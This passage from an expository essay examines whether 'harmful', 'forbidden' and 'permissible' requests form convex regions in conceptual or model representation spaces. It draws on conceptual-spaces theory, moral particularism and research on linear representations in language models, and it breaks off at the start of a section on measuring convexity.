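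The last main argument is about communication, which Jäger and Robert van Rooij modelled as a game. One player sees a point in a space and sends one of a fixed number of words, and the other guesses the point from the word. Both score higher the closer the guess is to the point. In the stable outcome they identify, the second player has one best guess for each word, and the first player uses the word whose guess is nearest to the point. This is nearest-prototype sorting again, but the players don't need prototypes in advance. Hernández-Conde objects that Jäger's work assumes Euclidean distance, which guarantees convex categories, so the result can't count as evidence for convexity.

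Warglien and Gärdenfors (2013), in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, drop the assumption that speakers share a conceptual space. Their argument rests on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If a continuous function maps a convex, closed and bounded set into itself, it leaves at least one point unchanged. They model a round of conversation as such a function, which turns one speaker's meaning into the other's interpretation and back. A fixed point is then a meaning on which the speakers agree.

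Convexity is sufficient for this result but not necessary. The theorem also covers a crescent, which can be bent into a disc without tearing. It fails for a ring, because rotating the ring slightly moves every point. The need to agree may therefore be a reason to avoid regions with holes, but it is not a reason to prefer a disc to a crescent.

### Swans, apples and children

Concepts that span several domains raise further difficulties. Swans are black or white, and Hernández-Conde notes that every path between those colours passes through colours that swans don't have. Apples may be red or green, but the colours in between include orange. An apple's outline is not convex either, because of the dent at the stalk.

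Gärdenfors answers that colour does not determine whether a bird is a swan. If explorers found a yellow bird that was like a swan in every other way, they would call it a swan, as Europeans did with the black swans of Australia. The reply about apples is that the thesis concerns the set of apple shapes, not the outline of any one apple. It requires only that a shape between two apple shapes is also an apple shape.

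The answer about swans works, but it makes the thesis harder to test. If a defender can drop any domain in which a concept has a gap, few concepts will count as counterexamples. To test the thesis on harmfulness, researchers would have to say in advance which features of a request matter.

Correlations between dimensions cause a different problem. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, consider children in a space of age and height. Because these dimensions are separable, Bechberger and Kühnberger use city-block distance. A point is "between" two others if a shortest path along the grid can pass through it, and only boxes with sides parallel to the axes are convex in this sense. A box that contains a small baby and a tall twelve-year-old also contains a one-year-old who is 1.40 metres tall. To exclude such children,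 they give up convexity and use star-shaped regions with blurred edges. The alternative is to divide childhood into smaller concepts, such as "infant", "toddler" and "teenager", which each fit a box much better.

### Whether "harmful" is a natural concept

For Douven and Gärdenfors, natural concepts are the cells into which a good engineer would divide a similarity space for a creature that has limited memory and must classify things correctly, learn quickly and communicate. There should be few enough cells to remember but enough to guide action. Each should have a prototype that represents its members well and is easy to tell from the other prototypes.

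"Harmful" meets the standard of guiding action, since it helps decide whether a model should answer. But a request for help poisoning someone is a poor representative of a request for help defrauding pensioners. In this way "harmful" resembles "things to carry out of a burning house", the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's example of a category made up for a purpose. Those things have little in common except a reason to save them, and such categories are not natural in the theory's sense.

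However, Gärdenfors holds that every content word except a noun refers to a single domain, so the adjective "harmful" should correspond to one convex region in one domain. The rule has exceptions, such as "ripe", an adjective that describes a fruit's colour, taste and texture.

Corina Strößner, a philosopher, argues in *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces* that the usual case for convexity does not extend easily to concepts with several domains, and proposes further criteria for them. One concerns how densely instances fill the space. If f(x) is the density at x, a natural concept should satisfy

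f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≥ min(f(x), f(y))

for any two points x and y in its region and any t between 0 and 1. The density may fall towards the edges but may not dip between two well-populated places. If harmful requests form one clump for poisonings and another for frauds, with almost nothing in between, "harmful" fails this test. The natural concepts would then be the separate kinds of harm, and the theory would give no reason to expect their union to be convex.

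Whether "harmful" is convex also depends on the space. Douven and Gärdenfors give avoiding poisonous mushrooms as one example of what concepts are for. Poisonous mushrooms are scattered among edible ones in a space of colours and shapes, but on a scale of toxicity they occupy everything above a threshold. Harmful requests may also be scattered in a space of topics and wordings but fill a half-space, which is convex, if one dimension measures the damage an answer would do. "Harmful" would then be like "hot", which has no prototype and occupies the open end of a scale.

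Scholz and Vosgerau warn that if theorists may choose the space, even a contrived concept such as "cat-or-electron" could count as natural. They conclude that convexity identifies concepts that are efficient for a mind to use, not divisions that exist in the world. The danger is smaller with language models because training, rather than a theorist, determines the representation space, although researchers still choose the layer and token position.

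Balkenius and Gärdenfors distinguish psychological spaces, which come from judgements of similarity, from neural spaces, which come from the activity of cells. The convexity thesis is about psychological spaces, but a model's representation space is more like a neural one. The two kinds of space can have different shapes even when both are simple. For example, the signals from the eye's colour receptors fill a cube, while the colours people perceive form a double cone.

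The thesis would also hold for activations if the map from activations to the conceptual space were affine, but with a nonlinear map, the region of harmful requests in activation space could have almost any shape.

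## Harmful, forbidden, permissible, refused: what shape each label should have

The theory of conceptual spaces predicts little about the shape of "harmful". The logic of rules predicts more, because "and", "or" and "unless" each change a region in a definite way. The predictions differ between the four labels a request can carry: harmful, forbidden, permissible and refused.

A request is harmful if fulfilling it would cause or enable harm. It is a policy violation if it breaks at least one prohibition in a stated set of rules. It is permissible if the rules, with all their exceptions, allow the model to fulfil it. It is refused if the model declines it, with or without good reason.

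These labels come apart in ordinary cases. The last column shows what a model might plausibly do.

| Request | Harmful | Policy violation | Permissible | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer asks how to "kill a Python process", meaning to stop a program | no | no | yes | yes |
| A customer asks a bank's assistant for a soup recipe, and its rules limit it to banking | no | yes | no | yes |
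| Someone wants messages that will turn a lonely widower against his children, and the rules mention only weapons, fraud and malware | yes | no | yes | no |
| A poison-control doctor asks for a lethal dose, which the rules forbid except to such doctors | no | yes | yes | no |

The widower's case depends on a gap in the rules. A catch-all rule against causing harm would close it, but someone would then have to judge what counts as harm.

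The shape of the refused region can't be derived from a definition of refusal, because it depends on what the model learned in training. A model could learn a separate trigger for each kind of forbidden request, which would make the region a union of smaller regions, one per trigger. It could also learn a single threshold on violent-sounding words, which would make it refuse the Python question. Since models appear to encode harmfulness and refusal separately, a convex harmful region would be only weak evidence that the refused region is convex.

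### How harms combine

The shape of the harmful region depends on the formula that turns several quantities into a verdict. Under the earlier rule, with separate limits of 3 on help with poisoning and help with fraud, a request at (2, 2) is harmless and only the harmless region is convex. If total damage is what matters and the limit of 3 applies to the sum, the same request totals 4 and is harmful. The boundary is then a straight line, so both regions are convex.

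Multiplying scores has the opposite effect to setting a separate limit on each. Suppose severity and likelihood are each scored from 0 to 10, and a request is harmful if their product, the expected harm, exceeds 20. A general question about how nerve agents affect the body might have severity 10 and likelihood 1, and a request for an itching-powder prank might have severity 1 and likelihood 10. Both products are 10, so both requests are harmless, but their midpoint, (5.5, 5.5), has a product of about 30 and is harmful. The harmless region is therefore not convex.

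The harmful region is convex in this case, meaning that everything between two harmful requests is also harmful. A product exceeds 20 exactly when the sum of the two logarithms exceeds log 20. That sum is a concave function, so its value at any point between two others is at least the lower of their values.

### Prohibitions

Let x be a list of scores for the features that a set of rules mentions, and suppose that each rule i forbids a request when one weighted sum of those scores is too high, that is, when wᵢ · x > cᵢ. Then

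- a request is a policy violation if wᵢ · x > cᵢ for at least one i;
- a request breaks no rule if wᵢ · x ≤ cᵢ for every i.

If the rules have no exceptions, the permissible requests are those that break no rule. Their region is an intersection of half-spaces, a convex polytope, which some researchers have fitted to activations as a safe region. The forbidden region is a union of half-spaces, which is convex only if one rule makes all the others redundant, leaving a flat boundary, or if the rules permit nothing.

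Using one linear detector per rule, and labeling an input forbidden if any of them fires, reproduces such a policy exactly, which a single linear detector for "forbidden" cannot do.

This derivation assumes that each prohibition is a half-space, but many are not. For example, a rule against detailed instructions for dangerous procedures might apply only when detail and danger both exceed 4. With detail as the first coordinate and danger as the second, a thorough cake recipe at (10, 0) is permissible, and so is a passing mention of nerve agents at (0, 10). Their midpoint, (5, 5), breaks the rule. Because both conditions must hold for the rule to apply, the forbidden region is a convex corner of the plane, and the permissible region around it is not convex.

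As with conceptual spaces, a nonlinear map between activations and features could change these shapes.

### Exceptions on two axes

When rules have exceptions, a request is permissible if it breaks no rule or if an exception covers it. The permissible region is therefore the union of the regions that meet each condition.

Let d be the danger of the information and a the strength of the asker's authorisation, both from 0 to 10. The rule forbids giving out information with d above 4, unless a is at least 7.

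| Point | Request | d | a | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | An anonymous user asks which household cleaners are unsafe to mix | 2 | 0 | Permissible, because d is low |
| B | A verified poison-control doctor asks for the lethal dose of a heart drug | 8 | 8 | Permissible, because of the exception |
| M | A user with a student card asks at what dose the drug becomes toxic | 5 | 4 | Forbidden |

M is the midpoint of A and B, so the permissible region is not convex. It consists of a vertical strip where d is at most 4 and a horizontal strip where a is at least 7. The forbidden region, the corner where d exceeds 4 and a is below 7, is convex. Without the exception, the boundary would be the straight line d = 4 and both regions would be convex.

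An exception with a fixed cut-off bends the boundary, but one that requires more authorisation as the danger rises can leave it flat. Suppose a request is permissible whenever d ≤ a + 3. All three requests now pass, since 2 ≤ 3, 8 ≤ 11 and 5 ≤ 7, and the boundary is a straight line again.

Policies also put limits on their exceptions. If we return to the fixed cut-off and add a rule that nobody may have information with d above 9, a request at (5, 6) is forbidden for lack of authorisation and one at (10, 10) is forbidden by the new limit. Their midpoint, (7.5, 8), is permissible, so the forbidden region is not convex. The permissible region is not convex either, because the line from A to B still passes through the forbidden region at M. When a policy has many prohibitions, each with its own exceptions, usually neither region is convex, because the forbidden region is a union of corners and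 the permissible region is an intersection of unions.

### When context reverses the label

In some settings, unlike in the examples so far, more danger can make a request more acceptable. Suppose a poison-control service has an assistant that people without credentials may ask only about matters of low danger, while doctors who sign in may ask only about serious poisonings. With both cut-offs at 5, a request is permissible if danger and authorisation are both low or both high.

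No straight line separates the permissible requests from the forbidden ones. The permissible requests at (2, 2) and (8, 8) have the midpoint (5, 5), and so do the forbidden requests at (2, 8) and (8, 2). A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two endpoints, so (5, 5) would have to score on both sides of the threshold.

Neither region is convex. The requests at (1, 4) and (6, 9) are permissible, but their midpoint, (3.5, 6.5), is forbidden. The requests at (4, 9) and (9, 4) are forbidden, but their midpoint, (6.5, 6.5), is permissible.

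The label depends on the sign of (d − 5)(a − 5), which multiplies out to

da − 5d − 5a + 25.

The score is not a linear function of d and a, but adding their product as a third coordinate, z = da, makes it linear. The score is then z − 5d − 5a + 25, and a plane divides the two classes.

| d | a | z = da | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 | Permissible |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 9 | Permissible |
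| 2 | 8 | 16 | −9 | Forbidden |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | −9 | Forbidden |

Both decision regions are now half-spaces and therefore convex, but the regions that requests occupy are not convex. Every request lies on the saddle-shaped surface z = da. The midpoint of (2, 2, 4) and (8, 8, 64) is (5, 5, 34), which scores 9 and counts as permissible. A request with d = 5 and a = 5 has z = 25, so no request can be at that midpoint.

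Which extra coordinate helps depends on the rule. The product does not give a flat boundary for the rule with the authorisation exception, which forbids a request when d − 4 and 7 − a are both positive. Their product is also positive when both are negative, as for a harmless question from a fully authorised asker. The smaller of the two numbers works because it is positive only when both are. The smaller of any u and v is u − ReLU(u − v), so a single ReLU unit is enough to compute it from u and v. A boundary that is bent before a layer of a model could therefore be flat after it, if the layer computes such a number.

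### Moral principles as regions

Martin Peterson applied the theory of conceptual spaces to ethics in his 2017 book *The Ethics of Technology*. He defends five principles, on costs and benefits, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. Each has one or more paradigm cases, which are points in a space where distance represents moral dissimilarity. For autonomy, one paradigm is China's internet censorship. A new case falls under the principle with the nearest paradigm, and the other principles get no weight, as Shea (2019) explains in a review of the book. Peterson allows a paradigm to be found either by picking a clearly typical case or by averaging the cases to which people already apply the principle, much as the difference-in-means method averages a class of prompts.

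With one paradigm per principle and Euclidean distance, the regions are Voronoi cells and therefore convex. But they show which principle applies to a case, not whether the act is right. Each of the five principles says "an intervention is morally right only if" it meets some condition, such as creating no unfair inequalities. If every condition applied everywhere, the right acts would form the intersection of the sets that meet each condition, like requests that break no rule. Under Peterson's method, only one condition applies in each cell. If meeting it is enough, the right acts form a union of up to five pieces, one per cell. That union need not be convex, even if every piece is.

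Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, tested whether people's judgements contain such regions. They surveyed 475 engineering students and kept 392 after excluding those who failed attention checks, misunderstood the instructions or said they had made too little effort. The students read ten cases of 100 to 200 words, two for each principle, including the Challenger disaster and a dispute over a rocket launch site. They rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs of cases on a seven-point scale and chose the principle that should apply to each case, with "none" as an option. Two groups did these tasks in opposite orders.

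Multidimensional scaling turned the average ratings into maps. In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle lay close together, whichever task the students had done first. In two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases overlapped. The intended principle was the most popular one for every case, with shares ranging from 46% for a case about the cost of carbon emissions to 86% for the Challenger disaster.

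The average hides a good deal of disagreement among students. Ratings from pairs of students correlated at only 0.29 in one group and 0.23 in the other, and just 9% of students matched all ten cases to the intended principles. The maps also depended on having two cases per principle. When Verheyen and Peterson kept only one, most of the 32 possible sets of five cases failed a test that compared the real ratings with shuffled ones. They conclude that the structure is mostly local, meaning it comes more from the similarity within each pair of cases than from the overall arrangement.

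The study is even weaker evidence about convexity. It used two cases per principle, so each region is a union of two Voronoi cells, which may not be convex, and two cases cannot show whether the points between them belong to the same principle. The students also did not have to choose whether each act was right, so the results are not evidence about the shape of the permissible region.

The students' similarity ratings give a hint about how people group moral problems. Verheyen and Peterson reason that if people judged similarity by a single principle, all cases that satisfied it would look alike and all violations would look very different from them. They did not find this polarisation in the ratings. The students seem to have grouped cases by the kind of issue at stake rather than by verdict. A model that did the same would have separate clusters for separate kinds of harm.

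Critics doubt that moral similarity is well defined. Shrader-Frechette (2017), in a review of *The Ethics of Technology*, asks in what respect the cases are supposed to be similar. One person may compare them by their potential for catastrophe and another by fairness, in which case averaging their answers mixes different concepts. Random or wholly private standards would not have produced the stable group averages, which answers part of this objection.

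Shrader-Frechette also argues that Peterson's short descriptions steer people towards one principle. The description of Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power mentioned the Fukushima meltdowns but left out cost, fairness and autonomy, and most respondents chose the precautionary principle. The same problem arises with language models, because a prompt also contains only some of the relevant facts. If it doesn't say whether the asker is authorised, requests with different correct labels would be at the same point in representation space.

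Lokhorst (2018), in the review *Martin Peterson*, points out that four or six principles would divide the space just as well as five. Even specialists may disagree about the paradigms. Shea notes that only 41% of the philosophers Peterson surveyed applied the sustainability principle to a climate case that Peterson treats as a paradigm for that principle.

If a principle has several paradigms, its region can overlap with those of other principles. Peterson holds that acts in the overlap are right to some degree and wrong to some degree, so there is no sharp line between right and wrong. A yes-or-no label for permissibility would have to draw one somewhere in the overlap, and the principles would not determine where.

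### The particularist reply

Moral particularists doubt that fixed principles can sort right acts from wrong ones. Their main argument is the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. Illegality usually counts against an act, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of someone who breaks a law to protest against it, for whom the illegality is a reason to act. A feature can also lose its relevance, as when having borrowed a book, normally a reason to return it to the lender, is perhaps no reason to do so if the lender stole it.

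In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) separates two claims in the work of Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist: holism, and the claim that reasons do not simply add up to a verdict. Together, these claims contradict the view that we should judge an act by adding the weights of the reasons for it, subtracting the weights of the reasons against it, and comparing the total with those of the alternatives.

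If each feature always has the same weight per unit, every act's total is a linear function of the features, like a category's score in a linear classifier. The region where one act has the highest total is therefore convex, and if the only options are to answer a request or decline it, a single hyperplane separates the two regions.

Holism doesn't fit this picture, and neither does the poison-control rule. In the score (d − 5)(a − 5), danger has a weight of a − 5, which is negative for an anonymous user and positive for a doctor who has signed in. Danger therefore counts against one request and in favour of another, even though the same short formula labels every case.

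Defenders of principles give essentially this reply. Holism allows for a finite set of rules governing when a feature counts and in which direction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). The simplest such rule has a built-in exception, like "killing is wrong except in self-defence", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* discusses. Dancy answers that even if holism is logically compatible with principles, it would make them "cosmic accidents". Holism alone is therefore a reason to expect curved or broken boundaries, but not boundaries that no formula can describe.

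A stronger form of particularism implies that no finite list of extra coordinates could flatten the boundary between right and wrong. On Berker's reading, particularists hold, as well as holism, that no finite formula, additive or otherwise, leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict. Berker objects that the two claims together leave the idea of a reason without content. He compares them to a physics in which the pull of one body on another depends on everything else present and no formula combines the separate pulls, so that it is unclear what a separate pull is.

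A trained model, however, is a finite formula, so any boundary it computes has a finite description. If the stronger particularists are right, any such boundary will put some requests on the wrong side, but this does not settle whether the model's regions are convex.

Some particularists also hold that the moral is "shapeless". *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) describes this as the thesis that the acts a moral term applies to have no natural feature in common. If so, harmful requests would be scattered through any space built from topics and wordings. *Shapelessness in Context* (Väyrynen) argues that general factors not specific to evaluation can explain why moral terms seem shapeless. Most parties to the debate also accept that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. A space with enough features would therefore separate harmful requests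 from harmless ones, though perhaps into a great many regions.

Even Dancy has conceded that a few features, such as the intentional infliction of undeserved pain, may count the same way everywhere. If a prohibition rested on such a feature alone, context could not reverse it, but its boundary could still bend where other features affect how much the pain counts.

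## The linear representation hypothesis and what it implies about regions

The rules in the previous section divide a space whose axes are features, such as danger and authorisation. The resulting shapes carry over to a model's activations if each feature is a linear function of the activation. The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent concepts as directions, gives some reason to expect this. The hypothesis does not imply that any particular concept fills a convex region.

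### Three senses of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three versions of the hypothesis.

- Subspace: words that differ only in the concept differ by parallel vectors, so "queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man".
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from an activation.
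- Intervention: adding a fixed vector to an activation changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

They connect the three at the model's last step, where the score of each word is the dot product of the final activation λ and that word's own vector γ. After softmax, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If every male–female pair differs by a positive multiple a of the same direction g, the log-odds for any such pair are a(λ · g), so a single probe along g measures the concept for all of them.

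The best direction for steering a concept may differ from the best direction for reading it. Suppose that the reading direction g is (1, 0) for male–female and (1, 1) for English–French. Adding (1, 0) to the activation makes "queen" more likely than "king", but it also makes French more likely. Adding (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from (1, 0), changes only the sex, because its dot product with (1, 1) is zero.

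The two coincide under what Park, Choe and Veitch call a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. They estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors. An inner product has to be chosen because training does not fix the angles. Multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix, and the activations by its inverse transpose, leaves every probability unchanged. This change preserves convexity but not angles or nearest points. For a related reason, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations are considered the same.

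Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. For each pair of words, they compared the difference between the two vectors with the average difference across the concept's other pairs. These differences aligned much more closely than those for random word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. The French–Spanish direction also separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the male–female direction did not. When they added enough of the male–female steering vector after "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word.

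The proofs cover only the final layer and concepts that pairs of single words can express. No pair of words differs only in whether answering a request would cause harm. Researchers instead find harmfulness directions by comparing prompts, often in earlier layers, so they have to test whether a direction they can use to detect harmfulness can also be used to steer it.

### From a direction to a region

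A direction ranks activations, but a region also needs a threshold. For "king" and "queen", the natural threshold is λ · g = 0, where the two words are equally likely, and it is the same for every male–female pair. If we require a probability of 90% instead, the log-odds must exceed 2.2, and the threshold becomes 2.2/a, which differs from pair to pair. Harmfulness has no such midpoint, so whoever deploys a probe chooses the threshold, often by deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. One direction can therefore define many different half-spaces.

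Location matters for steering too. In *MaxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of finding concepts such as animals, countries and days of the week in four models. Each method produced a geometric object, such as a line or a plane. They drew points s from this object, replaced the activation h with (1 − α)h + αs, and checked whether the model then wrote about the concept. Flat sets that need not pass through the origin steered more reliably than single directions, and much of this advantage came from the sets' location rather than their direction. No method consistently beat asking for the concept in the prompt.

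Suppose a model represents several features linearly, as f(x) = Wx + b, and all of them can vary independently. Then a set of feature values is convex exactly when the set of activations that produce those values is convex. If a policy forbids a request when its poisoning score or its fraud score is too high, the forbidden region is non-convex in the space of scores, so it is also non-convex in activation space.

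Requests are easier to separate with a half-space when features are either on or off. If p is 1 for requests about poisoning and 0 otherwise, and f does the same for fraud, the harmful requests are those with p + f > 0.5. This half-space differs from the non-convex region where p or f exceeds 0.5, for instance at (0.4, 0.4), but no real request lies there. A half-space can also handle a single exception. If a is 1 for authorised askers and 0 otherwise, p − a > 0.5 selects the poisoning requests from unauthorised askers.

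A linear probe can fail to capture two rules with separate exceptions, even if every feature is either on or off. For example, a policy might forbid giving out lethal doses to anyone except doctors, and writing phishing emails for anyone except security testers who have their client's consent.

| Request | Lethal dose | Phishing | Doctor | Tester | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor asks for a lethal dose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Permissible |
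| A tester asks for a phishing email | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Permissible |
| A doctor asks for a phishing email | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Forbidden |
| A tester asks for a lethal dose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Forbidden |

The two permissible requests and the two forbidden ones have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so no hyperplane separates the permissible requests from the forbidden ones. Whichever label the midpoint gets, the region for the other label is not convex. The hypothesis can therefore hold perfectly for all four features and still fail for permissibility. The model could fix this by computing a fifth feature, whether the asker's credentials fit the request, and representing it as a direction too.

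### Categories as polytopes

Many concepts have no natural opposite to pair with. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to features such as "is an animal". They require that adding the animal vector make animal words more likely without favouring one animal over another. It follows that all animal words, such as "cat" and "dog", have the same dot product with the vector, and that all other words have a dot product of zero if the origin is in the right place. They expect this to hold only approximately in real models.

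The shared dot product gives each feature vector a length, so the vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish have definite endpoints. Park and colleagues represent the whole category as the convex hull of these endpoints, which is a polytope. *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, a poster by the same group, gives a condition under which the polytope is a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron. The condition is that for every way of dividing the probability among the members, some context produces that division.

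The polytope is defined as a convex hull, so its convexity is not a finding about language models. In the theory, the words for each kind of animal sit at that kind's vertex, and a point halfway between the bird and fish vertices need not represent any animal, so the polytope is not the region that animals occupy. If poisoning, fraud and malware had vectors of this sort, they would be the corners of a triangle, but the theory does not imply that activations inside the triangle are harmful or that those outside it are harmless.

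A hyperplane can separate any group of a simplex's vertices from the rest. If a model gathered each kind of request tightly around its own vertex, a linear probe could therefore enforce any policy that forbids some kinds and allows the others. There is some reason to expect this arrangement near the end of a network. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews work on neural collapse, in which the categories of a trained classifier converge to the vertices of a simplex at the final layer. It also reviews later work that found a similar structure in language models.

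To test the theory, Park and colleagues took 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, they estimated each noun group's vector from 70% of its words. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the remaining 30% scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. Adding the vector from plants to animals raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. The log-odds of reptile words over mammal words fell by only 0.06 on average, although the change for individual pairs of words varied by about 1.2 either way.

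The theory also predicts that the vector for a broad category, such as "animal", is at right angles to the difference between it and the vector for a narrower category, such as "mammal". The measured cosines were close to zero, as predicted.

### The nonsense control

Random vectors in a space of many dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that both the right angles and the polytopes appear whether or not the categories mean anything. They reran the published code on emotion words and on five nonsense categories, each a list of roughly a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same right angles as with animals. The nonsense categories also formed simplices. When they replaced Gemma's word vectors with random, untrained ones, they found the same right angles, and the animal categories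 still formed simplices.

Part of their explanation is whitening, the step that puts the causal inner product into practice. It rescales the space so that the word vectors vary equally in all directions, which pushes them towards right angles with each other. Imagine a model with six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions. After whitening, the six vectors can be exactly perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". With the lengths that Park and colleagues prescribe, the vectors are

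blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The step from blegg to lant is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0). Its dot product with blegg is zero, so the predicted right angle appears even though the categories are invented. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so its vectors can't all be perpendicular, but random vectors would still be nearly perpendicular.

Separate polytopes are even easier to obtain. The convex hull of a few points in 2,048 dimensions has no volume, just as a triangle has no volume in three dimensions, so another random vector will almost never fall inside it. Finding that categories form separate polytopes is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything.

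Park replied to an earlier version of the critique, conceding that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointing out that the emotion plot had not used an estimated vector for joy. With an estimated vector, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, so the two were neither opposed nor perpendicular. One would expect a small positive value under the theory, since both vectors should share an "emotion" component.

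Park and colleagues then added controls to their paper. When they paired a narrow category with a randomly chosen broad one, the cosines were far from zero, so high dimension alone does not produce the right angles. They also shuffled the word vectors, so that a narrow category might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", while its broad category contained those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The right angles remained, so set inclusion was enough to produce them, much as in the blegg example.

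To remove this effect, they estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of words, so that the narrow set was no longer contained in the broad one. The shuffled vectors then had cosines of around −0.2, while the real ones stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the model's word vectors reflect the WordNet hierarchy, but it does not make the polytopes an empirical finding. Park's reply presents them as a consequence of the definitions and adds that in practice words scatter somewhat around the vertices.

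### Days on a circle

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes the linear representation hypothesis as two claims. The first, which the paper disputes, is that every representation lies along a line. The second is that a model's state is a sum of a few of these representations.

Their definition excludes features that only look multidimensional. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or never occur together, as with dog breeds. Otherwise it is irreducible. A feature whose values lie on a circle is irreducible because one coordinate restricts the other however the axes are rotated.

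Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and examined what each group represented. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay on a circle in order, and so did the months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use these circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Saturday.

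A straight line in the plane of the circle can separate any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, from the rest, but it cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. The average of all seven days is the centre of the circle, which does not represent any day. Linear probes may still work by using other dimensions. Engels and colleagues accept that the circles are linear in the weaker sense of lying in a flat subspace. They did not study whether harmfulness has an irreducible part.

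### Starting from regions

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) treats concepts as regions. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, which together define a half-space. A concept is the set of points that have all of its attributes. "Bird", for example, might be the intersection of the half-spaces for feathers, flight and laying eggs. Intersections of half-spaces are always convex, so every concept is convex by construction.

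The lattice handles "or" by combining two concepts into the smallest concept that covers both, which keeps only the attributes they share. Combining dogs and wolves gives something like "canine" or "predator". Suppose one kind of harmful request has only the attribute "helps with poisoning" and another has only "helps with fraud". They share no attributes, so their combination is the whole space, including every harmless request. If both also have the attribute "causes damage", their combination is the half-space for damage. Under this proposal, harmfulness is convex only if the model represents something that all harmful requests share and harmless ones lack.

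Xiong tested the half-spaces on five WordNet domains in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using attributes and labels that GPT-4o generated. The half-spaces had F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) of 78 to 83 for animals, plants and food, and 70 to 75 for events and cognition. A simpler method based on averages scored 50 to 68, and random directions scored 45 to 50. Half-spaces therefore fit many attributes fairly well, but the comparison did not include classifiers with curved boundaries, so it cannot show that the true boundaries are flat. The weaker results for abstract domains are probably the better guide to harmfulness, though larger models improved most on those domains.

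The second proposal comes from *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied DINOv2, a vision model, using a dictionary of 32,000 vectors. The vectors were further from perpendicular than the linear hypothesis predicts, and the activations within one image formed a connected, low-dimensional set. Fel and colleagues suggest that each activation is a sum of mixtures. For example, the activation for an image patch might be the sum of a mixture of animals that is mostly rabbit, a mixture of colours that is mostly brown and a mixture of textures that is mostly fluffy.

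Attention provides a mechanism for this. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1, so the output lies in the convex hull of those vectors. The model then adds the outputs of its heads. The set of all sums a + b, with a from a set A and b from a set B, is the Minkowski sum of A and B. It is convex if both sets are, because

t(a + b) + (1 − t)(a′ + b′) = [ta + (1 − t)a′] + [tb + (1 − t)b′],

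and each bracket stays in its own set. Fel and colleagues propose that concepts are bounded convex regions around typical examples, an idea they trace to Gärdenfors. Steering would then have a limit that a pure direction lacks, since a large enough push towards "rabbit" would carry the activation out of the rabbit region.

Even if all activations fill a convex set, the permissible ones may not. Take one segment from "lethal dose" to "phishing" and another from "doctor" to "tester". If the segments are not parallel, their Minkowski sum is a parallelogram with the four requests from the earlier policy at its corners. The permissible requests are at opposite corners, as are the forbidden ones, so the line between the permissible requests crosses the line between the forbidden ones in the middle.

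Language models also use attention, so part of the mechanism applies to them. But an attention head averages vectors that come from the prompt, so each prompt has its own convex hull, and the MLPs add terms that need not be averages.

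## How convexity is measured in trained networks

The arguments so far give reasons to expect different shapes, but only measurements on trained networks can show which ones occur. Tětková and colleagues introduced two convexity scores in a 2023 preprint, and a later version appeared in *Nature Communications* in July 2025. One score is measured along straight lines through representation space, and the other along chains of real inputs.

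### Two scores

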